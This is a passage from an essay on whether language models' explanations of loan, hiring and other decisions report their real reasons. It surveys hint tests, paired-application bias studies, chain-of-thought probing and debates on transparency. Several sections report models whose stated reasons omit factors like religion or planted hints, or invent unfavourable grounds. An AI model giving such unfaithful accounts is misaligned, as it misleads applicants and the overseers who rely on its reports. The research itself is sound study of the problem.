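The rates cover only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so Claude's 25% does not mean that three quarters of its explanations were false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one example, the reasoning after a hint skips options such as glaciers and grasslands and goes to the hinted answer. Such reasoning may really produce the answer, although it omits what steered it there.

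### Loan and job applications

Real applications contain no planted cause, so a tester first has to guess which factors might affect the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates this step. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors, such as religion or the formality of the writing. A program then produces two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and the model under test decides on both. The paper reports a factor if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant also counts as citing it.

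Researchers tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 CVs paired with job descriptions, and 1,500 invented university applications. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 read two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same concern. Overall, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

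A regulator who read only one of the responses would find nothing wrong with it, because lenders can properly consider debt and the figures were correct. Religion apparently affected how much the debt counted, but the regulator could see this only by comparing the two versions.

The hiring results fit what Karvonen and Marks found with the same CVs. Where a model had an uncited preference about gender or race, it favoured women or candidates with Black-associated names, by roughly 3 to 5 points. The method also found a preference nobody had been looking for, with QwQ-32B favouring Spanish speakers by 4 points without citing the language. For the other six models, the researchers set this factor aside because the models' reasoning cited it.

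An average effect doesn't show why one applicant received a particular decision. The researchers collected a single response to each version, and if a model sometimes answers the same question differently, some decisions will change by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a consistent shift in one direction over 2,500 applications, but a lender would need to run one person's application repeatedly before telling her that religion had decided her case.

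A model's general statements about its criteria need testing too. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models stated that gender should not influence immigration decisions, yet slightly preferred women when choosing between applicants. The statement was a claim about what is right, so it was not a false description of the models' own behaviour. It would become one if an organisation published it as a description of how its system works.

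### Incomplete and unsound explanations

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses *incompleteness* for an explanation's failure to mention a factor that influenced the decision, and *unsoundness* for its citing a factor that had no influence. The lender's published rule, for example, is incomplete.

An experiment by Matton and colleagues (2025) illustrates how a model's explanations can be incomplete. GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (candidate A) and a 26-year-old woman (candidate B). Over 100 trials, it chose A 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose A 70% of the time. The model attributed its choice to skills or character in about 85% of trials and to age in more than 60%, but never to gender. Its explanations also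 changed to suit the choice. An explanation for choosing the younger woman cited her problem-solving skills, while one for choosing the older woman cited her experience.

Matton's measure compares two numbers for each factor. The *causal effect* is how much the model's answers change when the factor changes. For gender, this is 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44 in Luo and colleagues' version of the measure. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that credit the factor, which for gender is 0. The score is the correlation between the two numbers across factors, so it is high if explanations mostly credit the factors that have large effects.

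Luo and colleagues then try to make incomplete explanations complete by changing the decision instead of the explanation:

1. The model decides and explains its decision.
2. A second model lists the factors in the application and marks the ones that the explanation credits.
3. The second model deletes every other factor from the application.
4. The first model decides again, in a new conversation, using only what is left.

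Suppose a language model decides exactly as the lender's formula does, refuses Ana, and cites only her income and missed payments. The procedure deletes her postcode and runs the model again. This time she scores 40 and gets the loan. The procedure has changed the decision to match the published rule, which was false before.

On questions with planted hints, the method raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion worked less well. It also made them less likely to mention the hints that still changed their answers. Qwen mentioned them 1.9% of the time, down from 22.5%, and Gemma never did, down from 12%.

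The gains were smaller on 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, and the margins of error overlapped. The number of influential but uncredited factors fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B but did not fall for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. This was because the smaller model credited different factors each time it answered, so the procedure kept deleting different things.

The method does not address unsound explanations, and it treats the factors as independent of each other. The second limitation is more serious for a lender, because other details can act as proxies for a deleted factor. Deleting Ana's postcode would achieve little if her file also named her local branch. The same applies to deleting a candidate's gender when her CV mentions a women's college.

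### Supplying what the model said was missing

Some explanations make a claim that can be tested. If a hiring model's stated reason for rejecting a CV is that it mentions no management experience, a tester can add a line about management and ask again. Rastogi (2026) ran this kind of test in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, but the candidates were possible answers to quiz-like questions about films and people, not job applicants. Each of six open models read a short profile of each candidate, chose one, and named a rival it had ruled out and the fact missing from that rival's profile. One model ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film.

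Any added sentence might make a model switch its choice, so Rastogi also tested an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the clearest comparison, with three models and about 380 questions, adding the missing fact made the model choose the rejected rival in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The two sentences had the same effect in more than nine cases out of ten. With three other models, or with six candidates instead of four, the difference was no longer significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons.

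The strongest result came from an irrelevant sentence, unrelated to the model's stated reason. In the six-candidate version, this sentence drew the model's choice more often when it appeared in the rejected rival's profile than when the same sentence appeared in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. The rival may simply be the runner-up, so that a small change is enough to tip the choice, but Rastogi could not confirm this. The results are also sensitive to errors in reading the model's answers. An early version of the program that read them recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

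So the evidence that these reasons affected the model's decisions is weak. Even if adding the missing fact clearly changed the model's answer, that would show only that the model responds to the fact when it is present. The second answer is a new decision about a different text, and the absence of the fact may not have caused the first rejection.

About a third of the model's specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model listed as missing. This simpler finding may be more useful to lenders, since a clerk could catch these errors by checking the letter against the file.

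### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model may use its chain of thought to work out an answer, with each line helping to produce the next, or it may arrive at an answer early and then write reasoning that fits. The text could look the same in both cases, so two teams looked inside models doing arithmetic.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained probes to read the answers from the models' internal values. The models evidently worked out the answers as they wrote. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, a probe could recover the value of A only about 18% of the time, but during the written steps it succeeded almost every time. Activation patching supported this conclusion, since replacing internal values from the written steps could change the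 final answer but replacing those from the question could not.

Kudo and colleagues left open whether the question had already determined what the model would write. This matters more in Ana's case, because her postcode could lead a model to focus on her modest income, and that reasoning could then actually cause the refusal. Claude Sonnet 4's two treatments of the same debts look like an example of this.

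Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found more mixed results when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers. They changed a digit in one written step, for example turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model's next number changed to match. On average, it did so 39.3% of the time. At the last step, where the model only has to copy out the sum, it gave the altered sum in about half the cases and the original in the rest. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model already had its answer when it gave the original sum, though it might instead have recalculated the sum from the earlier steps.

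Their further experiments suggest that the edit itself changes how the model works. Altering one of these numbers in the model's middle layers mostly changed the next number to match, but altering it in earlier or later layers mostly did not. They think the early layers may detect the inconsistency, after which the model relies on other information. If so, tests that edit the reasoning understate its importance when nobody interferes.

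The two results are easier to reconcile if models depend on written steps mainly for problems that are hard to solve without them. GPT-OSS-20B may be able to add two numbers without writing anything down. A model can also approve or refuse a loan without written reasoning, so a loan decision may be closer to simple addition in this respect.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence in favour of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They point out that models are misled by planted hints less and less often, so hint tests will eventually have nothing to measure. They instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

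A model first reads, say, a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then reads about a patient who differs in one or two respects and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the explanation has halved the errors and scores 0.5. An explanation that makes predictions worse gets a negative score.

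Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 0.11 and 0.37. These results weigh against those of the hint tests, because the cases come from ordinary data and nobody designed them to trick the models.

An explanation also counted as highly misleading if all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading it. The rate was between 5.8% and 8.8% for the listed commercial models, and around 13% and 15% for the two smallest open ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it steered the car into the men.

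The scores varied widely by subject, from 0.43 for diabetes to 0.06 for moral dilemmas. They depend just as much on the choice of test cases. When Luo and colleagues used the same measure on questions where a hint had changed the answer, Gemma-4-12B's explanations scored −0.19, which means they misled the predictor.

Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from unrelated models, so unrelated models could provide nearly nine tenths of the benefit.

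An explanation can also help someone predict a decision without reporting its cause. Suppose the model refuses Carl, who has missed payments and lives in a listed postcode, and explains its decision with the lender's published rule. If the rule correctly predicts the model's decision in 95% of similar cases, and a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation, the explanation scores 0.75. This is about twice the best score in the study, even though the explanation leaves out the postcode.

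An explanation can also be correct without improving predictions. If all the similar applicants live in Ana's postcode area, a letter that correctly gives her postcode as the reason for the decision may not improve any predictions.

### What the model thinks would have changed its answer

Ana could ask the model for a counterfactual explanation of its decision, but the model can generate one without testing any alternatives. Suppose again that the model's decisions match those of the lender's formula. If the explanation is that an income of 42 would have been enough, it is false, because she would have scored 27. An explanation giving 60 as enough would be true, but she would wait for a raise four times as large as necessary.

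*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne and others, 2025) studied whether language models can identify changes that would reverse their decisions. According to *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), this and other research has found that models often propose changes that would not reverse the decision or that are far larger than necessary. Mayne and others found that letting models reason for longer did not help. Later work found the problem less common in larger models.

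This is the easiest fault to catch in self-explanations. Before sending Ana the letter, the lender can enter the altered application in a new conversation, preferably several times, and check the model's decision.

### How much a tester can learn from outside

Except for the arithmetic experiments, these tests require only the ability to run the model, so a regulator or a customer of an AI company may well be able to do them.

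| Test | What a clear result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | The hint changed the answer, and the explanation left it out | How complete explanations are when nobody plants a hint |
| Change one factor in many applications | The factor affects decisions on average, and the model rarely cites it | Whether it decided a particular case |
| Supply the fact that the model called missing | The choice responds to that fact | Whether its absence caused the first rejection |
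| Predict similar cases from the explanation | The explanation contains information about what the model will do | Whether it names the causes |
| Run the model's own counterfactual | The stated change would, or would not, have reversed the decision | Whether the explanation omits other causes |

All five concern how the answer depends on the input, so none can confirm a claim about an intermediate step. They are also more useful for detecting a false explanation than for confirming a true one, because a tester may always have missed the factor that mattered.

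### Writing up another system's decision

Some lenders will keep a conventional scoring model and use a language model only to write the letter. The letter then explains the scoring model's decision rather than the language model's own, and it is much easier to check because the tester can compare it with the scoring model.

Arunkumar did this for 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including the American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation correctly cited the family's assets but left out the home. A family that acted on this explanation and applied again would be refused because of the home. The same would happen to Carl if the lender told him only about his missed payments.

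Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while everything else stays the same. When several reasons apply, an explanation that cites only one is recourse-valid only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven sets of rules, this almost never happened.

When a decision had several reasons, leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse-valid explanations in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23% to 70% of cases. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons. Asking for every reason helped every open model that had much room to improve.

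Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not show whether acting on them would reverse the refusal. On refusals with several reasons, true explanations were no more likely to be recourse-valid than others. Language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, including many that would have left the applicant with another refusal. When Arunkumar asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, the best one separated explanations that would work from those that would not almost perfectly. Even recourse-validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation can cite the right facts and still recommend the wrong change. When Arunkumar asked three open models to say what the applicant should change, the advice worked as written in only about 60% of the explanations that met the standard.

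In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied letters about decisions by statistical models, using 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on loans, employment, schooling and law school admission. For each decision, five language models wrote a letter from the three input variables that SHAP ranked most important. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated 98.6% of the time whether a variable had helped or hurt the person, but GPT-4o mini did so only 71.2% of the time.

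Most of these errors turned a point in the person's favour into a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call them *plausible falsehoods*. For example, some students who had never failed a class read that their record showed past challenges. An unfavourable decision seems to lead the models to supply unfavourable grounds when SHAP gives none. A lender that sent a letter like this would breach the American rule that lenders must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. Even a letter that reported SHAP perfectly could mislead, as the identical weights for Carl and Dora showed.

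### Worse explanations for some groups

Plausible but false explanations can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had this much experience, so only 37% of women were told correctly whether the most important variable had counted for or against them, compared with 70% of men. Young employees received less accurate letters than older ones for the same reason. When the researchers changed only the age label from young to older, the letters were no more accurate. The errors came from the model's assumption about experience, so hiding age or sex would not fix them. The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant gaps of this kind.

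Other gaps did come from the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%. The statement was accurate, but the letters were limited to 250 words, and those that included it mentioned fewer of the applicant's other circumstances. GPT-4o mini often mentioned students' poor health, sometimes as a cause of the decision, although the prediction model did not use it. Withholding the protected characteristics from the letter-writing model removed most differences of this type.

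*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports much broader disparities, but on weaker evidence. Five models explained decisions in 80 invented scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each pair of prompts fixed the decision and varied only the person's name or group. The paired explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. However, the test used the absolute size of each difference, which is above zero whenever two texts are not identical, so chance differences would also have counted as disparities.

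The direction of the differences is more informative. Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims made about one and a half fewer distinct points than those for Christians, but this result comes from only eight scenarios, repeated across the five models. Veldanda found no significant directional difference between explanations for racial minorities and those for White people. Instructing two of the models to explain decisions equally well to everyone did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or reading difficulty. This would be expected if much of the measured disparity was ordinary variation between texts.

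## Which kind of transparency people are owed

Suppose Ana's lender refuses her a loan and sends her a fluent letter that cites real figures from her file but gives the wrong reasons. Some philosophers and lawyers would say the lender owed her better reasons. Others would say a letter is worth little unless somebody can examine the model behind it. Both sides compare the model with a human loan officer, so they disagree about people as well as machines.

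### The argument for criteria

Those who think criteria-level disclosure is enough rely on three premises:

1. People contest a decision by contesting the reasons for it.
2. A full account of the mechanism would be unintelligible to them.
3. Human decision-makers only have to give reasons, and machines should not have to do more.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) supports the link between contesting a decision and knowing the reasons for it. Someone who asks "why?" about a decision wants a justification as well as a cause, and providing both takes much less than full transparency. If the lender tells Ana that her income was too low, she can send a payslip to show that its figure is wrong. If it cites her postcode, she can object that using it is unfair. Being told that a unit in the network had a value of 25 would not help her contest the decision.

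But contesting a reason only helps if the reason affected the decision. Suppose the lender tells Ana it refused her because she hadn't lived at her address long enough, and she proves that she has lived there for ten years. The lender can apologise for the mistake and still refuse her, because its model never used that information. So the premise supports disclosing *true* criteria, but leaves open how anyone can establish that they are true.

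People do struggle to understand mechanisms, but they also struggle with much simpler explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several standard explanations of a credit model, including importance scores from SHAP. From nine questionnaires and six interviews, the researchers concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. None of these explanations described the model's inner workings. People can also benefit from information they can't interpret themselves, as most patients do when a radiologist reads their brain scan.

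*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests substitutes for cases where nobody can explain each decision: published principles, short plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The review might help Ana most, since a loan officer could approve her without finding out why the model rejected her, but it would not help the next applicant from her street.

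### Whether machines face a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case for holding machines and people to the same standard. It borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain behaviour at the level of physics, of design, or of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A description of billions of neurons would be more detailed but less useful. Judges and officials also explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and desires, and nobody asks them for more detail.

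Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms should offer something equivalent, such as how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. In one of their examples, a driver learns that he would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if he had done 10% or less of his driving at night. They support a right to explanation but don't think it should extend to an algorithm's "innards".

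Zerilli and colleagues criticize a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people in medicine, law and finance cannot meet that standard either. For example, a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent, and higher courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They argue that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. However, they accept that stricter rules for machines would probably be right if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

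People may well overestimate how much they know about human decisions. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly why people demand explanations from algorithms, as Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

Still, evidence that loan officers often misreport their reasons does not show that it is acceptable to misreport them. One could equally respond by asking more of loan officers. Where that is impractical, it is still possible to ask more of machines, and Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that we should. Both sides agree that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design much more easily than anyone can inspect or rewire a brain, and they are responsible for that design. So the shared principle itself leads to a higher standard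 for algorithms, unless the cost is too great. (They also mention, without developing it, that people have a right to privacy and machines do not.)

Their main example is the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people on a Boeing 737 Max. An explanation in terms of beliefs would say that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. It would leave out the important facts that the design relied heavily on one sensor and that the sensor was faulty.

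Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every algorithm has reasons to report. They imagine an image network with 1,200 inputs that recognises dogs partly by computing

x₁⁷ · (1 / x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. For such networks, they say, we have no choice but to explain the design. This is less convincing than the Boeing case, because a list of weights is not yet an explanation, and interpretability research still leaves much of a large model's computation unexplained. The lender might be unable to meet either standard.

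Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people and machines may be equally opaque, but denies that this settles how far to trust them. Hill argues that human opacity is fairly uniform and familiar. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas AI systems are built from different datasets for different goals and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. The unstated preference for Spanish speakers that researchers found in one hiring model fits this worry, but they found it by comparing the model's answers, without looking inside the model.

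### How well people report their own reasons

Experiments have long suggested that the reasons people give are unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed studies suggesting that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position mattered, nearly everyone said it didn't.

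An older experiment by Norman Maier is a human version of the planted-hint test. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The answer was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord so that it swung, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning.

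A third study is closer to Ana's situation. Nisbett and Bellows gave people a job applicant's file and varied facts such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. For most of the judgments people made about her, the influences they reported did not match the real ones. Outsiders who had not read the file and only guessed what would sway someone gave nearly the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often explain their choices from common theories about what influences people.

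Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are wrong about what introspection should reveal. A shopper may truthfully report that she preferred the feel of one pair, for instance, even if its position made her think it felt better.

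Later researchers asked people to explain choices they had never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. Some cited details found only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the wording of reasons for real and swapped choices and found very few differences.

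This is troubling for anyone who judges explanations by how they sound. But picking a face takes seconds and has no consequences, while a loan officer works from a file and written rules, perhaps under a manager. The experiment also doesn't show that people misreport choices they really made, since nobody asked participants about those choices before the swap.

Giving a reason can also affect later choices. When participants saw the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and colleagues found a similar shift in political attitudes, which was still present a week later among people who had argued for the false answer. Some philosophers call this *mindshaping*: people who state a reason commit themselves to it and try to live up to it, partly because others criticise them if they don't. A loan officer who blames Ana's temporary job may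 start refusing other temporary workers. A program that writes letters for a separate scoring model has no such effect on the model. Human reasons are therefore a better guide to future decisions than the program's letters, but that doesn't make Ana's letter true.

### The census question

Courts don't simply accept the reasons people give for their decisions either. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York and others sued.

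In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could have supported adding a citizenship question to the census, but it sent the decision back because the reason he gave was not genuine. Records showed that he had wanted the question since shortly after taking office, and that the Justice Department asked for it only after his staff had looked for a department willing to do so. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise." Similarly, in American employment law, a worker can win a discrimination case by showing that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

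The reasons American officials and employers give have to be genuine, so the premise that people only have to give reasons is wrong, at least for them. But the census case does not support a general right to examine anyone's thinking. Courts normally accept an official's stated reason, and examine the thinking behind it only after a strong showing of bad faith. An additional, unstated motive is not enough to overturn a decision. The Supreme Court had blocked the plaintiffs from questioning Ross under oath, so the proof came from documents and other officials.

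This method would work against a lender whose managers chose postcodes to keep out Black applicants, because they would probably have written to each other about it. It would fail if the model had learned from past loans to penalize those postcodes, because nobody would have discussed the penalty and the only record of it would be the model.

### The argument for mechanism

The case for examining that record also has three premises:

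1. Stated criteria that nobody can check may be false.
2. Tests of a model's behaviour cover only the cases somebody tried.
3. Evidence from inside the model could expose a criterion that nobody stated or thought to test.

CK's phone contract and the experiments on self-explanations leave little doubt that unchecked criteria are dangerous. In *Show Us the Data*, Grant and Wischik (2020) expect this danger to shape lawsuits. A customer who trusts her bank may accept a general explanation, but one who is suing it will demand proof that the explanation is true. Grant and Wischik think litigants will therefore demand the training data, which will conflict with the privacy of everyone whose records are in it.

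The number of possible inputs limits what testing can cover. Thirty yes-or-no input variables have more than a billion combinations, and a model that reads letters or bank statements has no fixed list of variables. A system can also behave differently during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Independent researchers first became suspicious after measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, so better outside tests can sometimes solve this problem.

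The weakest premise is the one about finding an unknown criterion. Google's researchers did find one when they discovered that their network had learned to treat an arm as part of a dumbbell. But the studies of hiring and mortgage models looked for race or gender, which any competent tester would have thought of. Failing to find a representation also proves little, because the tool may miss it, as the autoencoders apparently did with race in the mortgage model.

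### Cheaper ways to find discrimination

A regulator who wants to know whether a lender discriminates could start with its results. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations publish the distribution of a system's decisions and its *error profile*, which shows how often it wrongly refuses or approves people in each group. Publishing this information does not help applicants cheat or competitors copy the system. If the figures look bad, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more.

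Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from listed postcodes and 1,000 from elsewhere, with similar incomes and payment records, and approves 450 of the first group and 700 of the second. This gap is easy to find, but errors are harder to work out because the lender never learns whether Ana would have repaid a loan it refused her. Cofone and Strandburg therefore let the distribution of decisions alone raise a presumption, and treat an organisation's inability to produce an error profile as a warning sign.

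Totals can also hide individual cases, as they did in the Bank of England researchers' mortgage experiment. A gap between groups also does not show what caused it, which matters more in American credit law now that the CFPB expects applicants to prove different treatment. If an engineer removed a model's representation of race and the model then approved applicants it had refused, that would be relevant to different treatment in a way that approval rates are not. Whether a court would accept it as proof is uncertain.

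### Whether a criterion is acceptable

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas raise a different objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They argue that interpretability helps with models that are *inscrutable*, meaning nobody can follow their rules, but not with models that are *nonintuitive*, meaning people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should work.

Suppose a perfect analysis finds that a model penalizes people for applying at three in the morning. Late applications might be a sign of financial trouble or a proxy for shift work, or the pattern might be an accident of the training data. Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle which. So that people can judge such a rule, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built the model, including what they were trying to predict and which alternatives they rejected.

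The objection also applies to criteria-level disclosure. Telling Ana that her postcode lowered her score by 15 points does not show whether it should have. But someone has to discover a penalty before anyone can ask whether it is fair, so interpretability is still useful even though it cannot settle that question.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations could often avoid choosing between the two kinds of transparency. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could use the explanation instead.

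She also disputes the common belief that simple models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables in a table. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if he is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

This rule was about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial tool that may use more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well.

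A lender with three input variables seems to have no good objection to this proposal. Its one-line formula could be both the model and the disclosure, and Ana could check her own score. The lender would still have to publish the formula it actually uses. The proposal is less helpful for lenders that want to use free text, because there may be no short formula that performs as well as a more complex model. Rules that are easy to read can also be objectionable. Rudin's list counts being young and male against a defendant, which may be unfair.

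### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh tries to say why anyone has a right to an explanation in the first place. Her argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. People live under institutions, such as employers and public offices, that have power over them and that they cannot easily avoid.
2. To look after their interests there, they need to be able to plan around the rules and to object when the rules, or their application, are wrong. She calls this *informed self-advocacy*.
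3. They can do neither unless they know which rules produced a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules.
4. This interest is important enough, and usually cheap enough to satisfy, to place a duty on the institution.

If this is right, the lender owes Ana a description of the rule that takes off 15 points for listed postcodes, and its reasons for using that rule. The description has to be true of its model, because she cannot plan around a rule that nobody applied. Neither a list of criteria nor a trace of the network would give her the lender's reasons. The argument does not show that the lender also owes her the network's internal totals.

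Some philosophers worry that opaque systems cannot supply explanations of this kind, which would make it odd to say that people have a right to them. One answer is that an institution that cannot explain its decisions should use a different system. The EU's highest court similarly refused to accept complexity as an excuse. Another objection is that experts could protect people's interests for them. They could for many purposes, but Ana would notice that a clerk recorded her income wrongly, and an auditor who studies thousands of refusals will not.

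### Advice or understanding

Planning and objecting can call for different explanations. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) describe a dispute over whether it is better to tell people what they could feasibly change to get a different decision (the *recourse-first* view) or to help them understand the decision they got (the *understanding-first* view). Sullivan and Kasirzadeh defend the understanding-first view.

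Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano defend recourse because people make plans that span years and need to know in advance which steps will work. Recourse also lets a system take account of what someone is willing to do.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply with the case of a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. His age counted most in the decision. But he can only change his debt and income, so a bank that prioritizes recourse tells him about those and not his age, and he never learns that he may have grounds for a complaint.

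They compare this to a fire that spread quickly through a block of flats because the developer had used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there. The tenants could act on this in their next home. But the landlord's explanation puts the responsibility for the fire on them, and recourse can similarly shift attention from the bank's rules to the applicant's finances.

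The example works because the landlord had broken the law. If a bank refuses an applicant for a lawful and sensible reason, such as large unpaid debts, telling him how much to pay off doesn't deflect blame from anyone. But the applicant cannot tell from the advice alone whether he was refused for such a reason. A letter could give the most influential factors first and then add advice, labelled as such. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work that treats recourse statements as recommendations rather than explanations, which would at least stop a lender from sending one and claiming to have explained its decision.

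### Different disclosures for different people

After the Lion Air crash, passengers' families needed to know that a single faulty sensor had led the plane to push its nose down, while investigators needed the plane's design. Several writers similarly propose giving the criteria for an automated decision to the person affected and the technical evidence to people who can assess it. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, notes that users, engineers and regulators need different amounts of detail. Engineers need the detail partly to make repairs, and *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* points out that explanations help people change the right part of a decision process after a complaint.

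Cofone and Strandburg work out this division most fully. They regard disclosure to the public as the gold standard, and would restrict the audience only for details that could help people cheat or copy. Applied to the invented lender, a version of their scheme might look like this:
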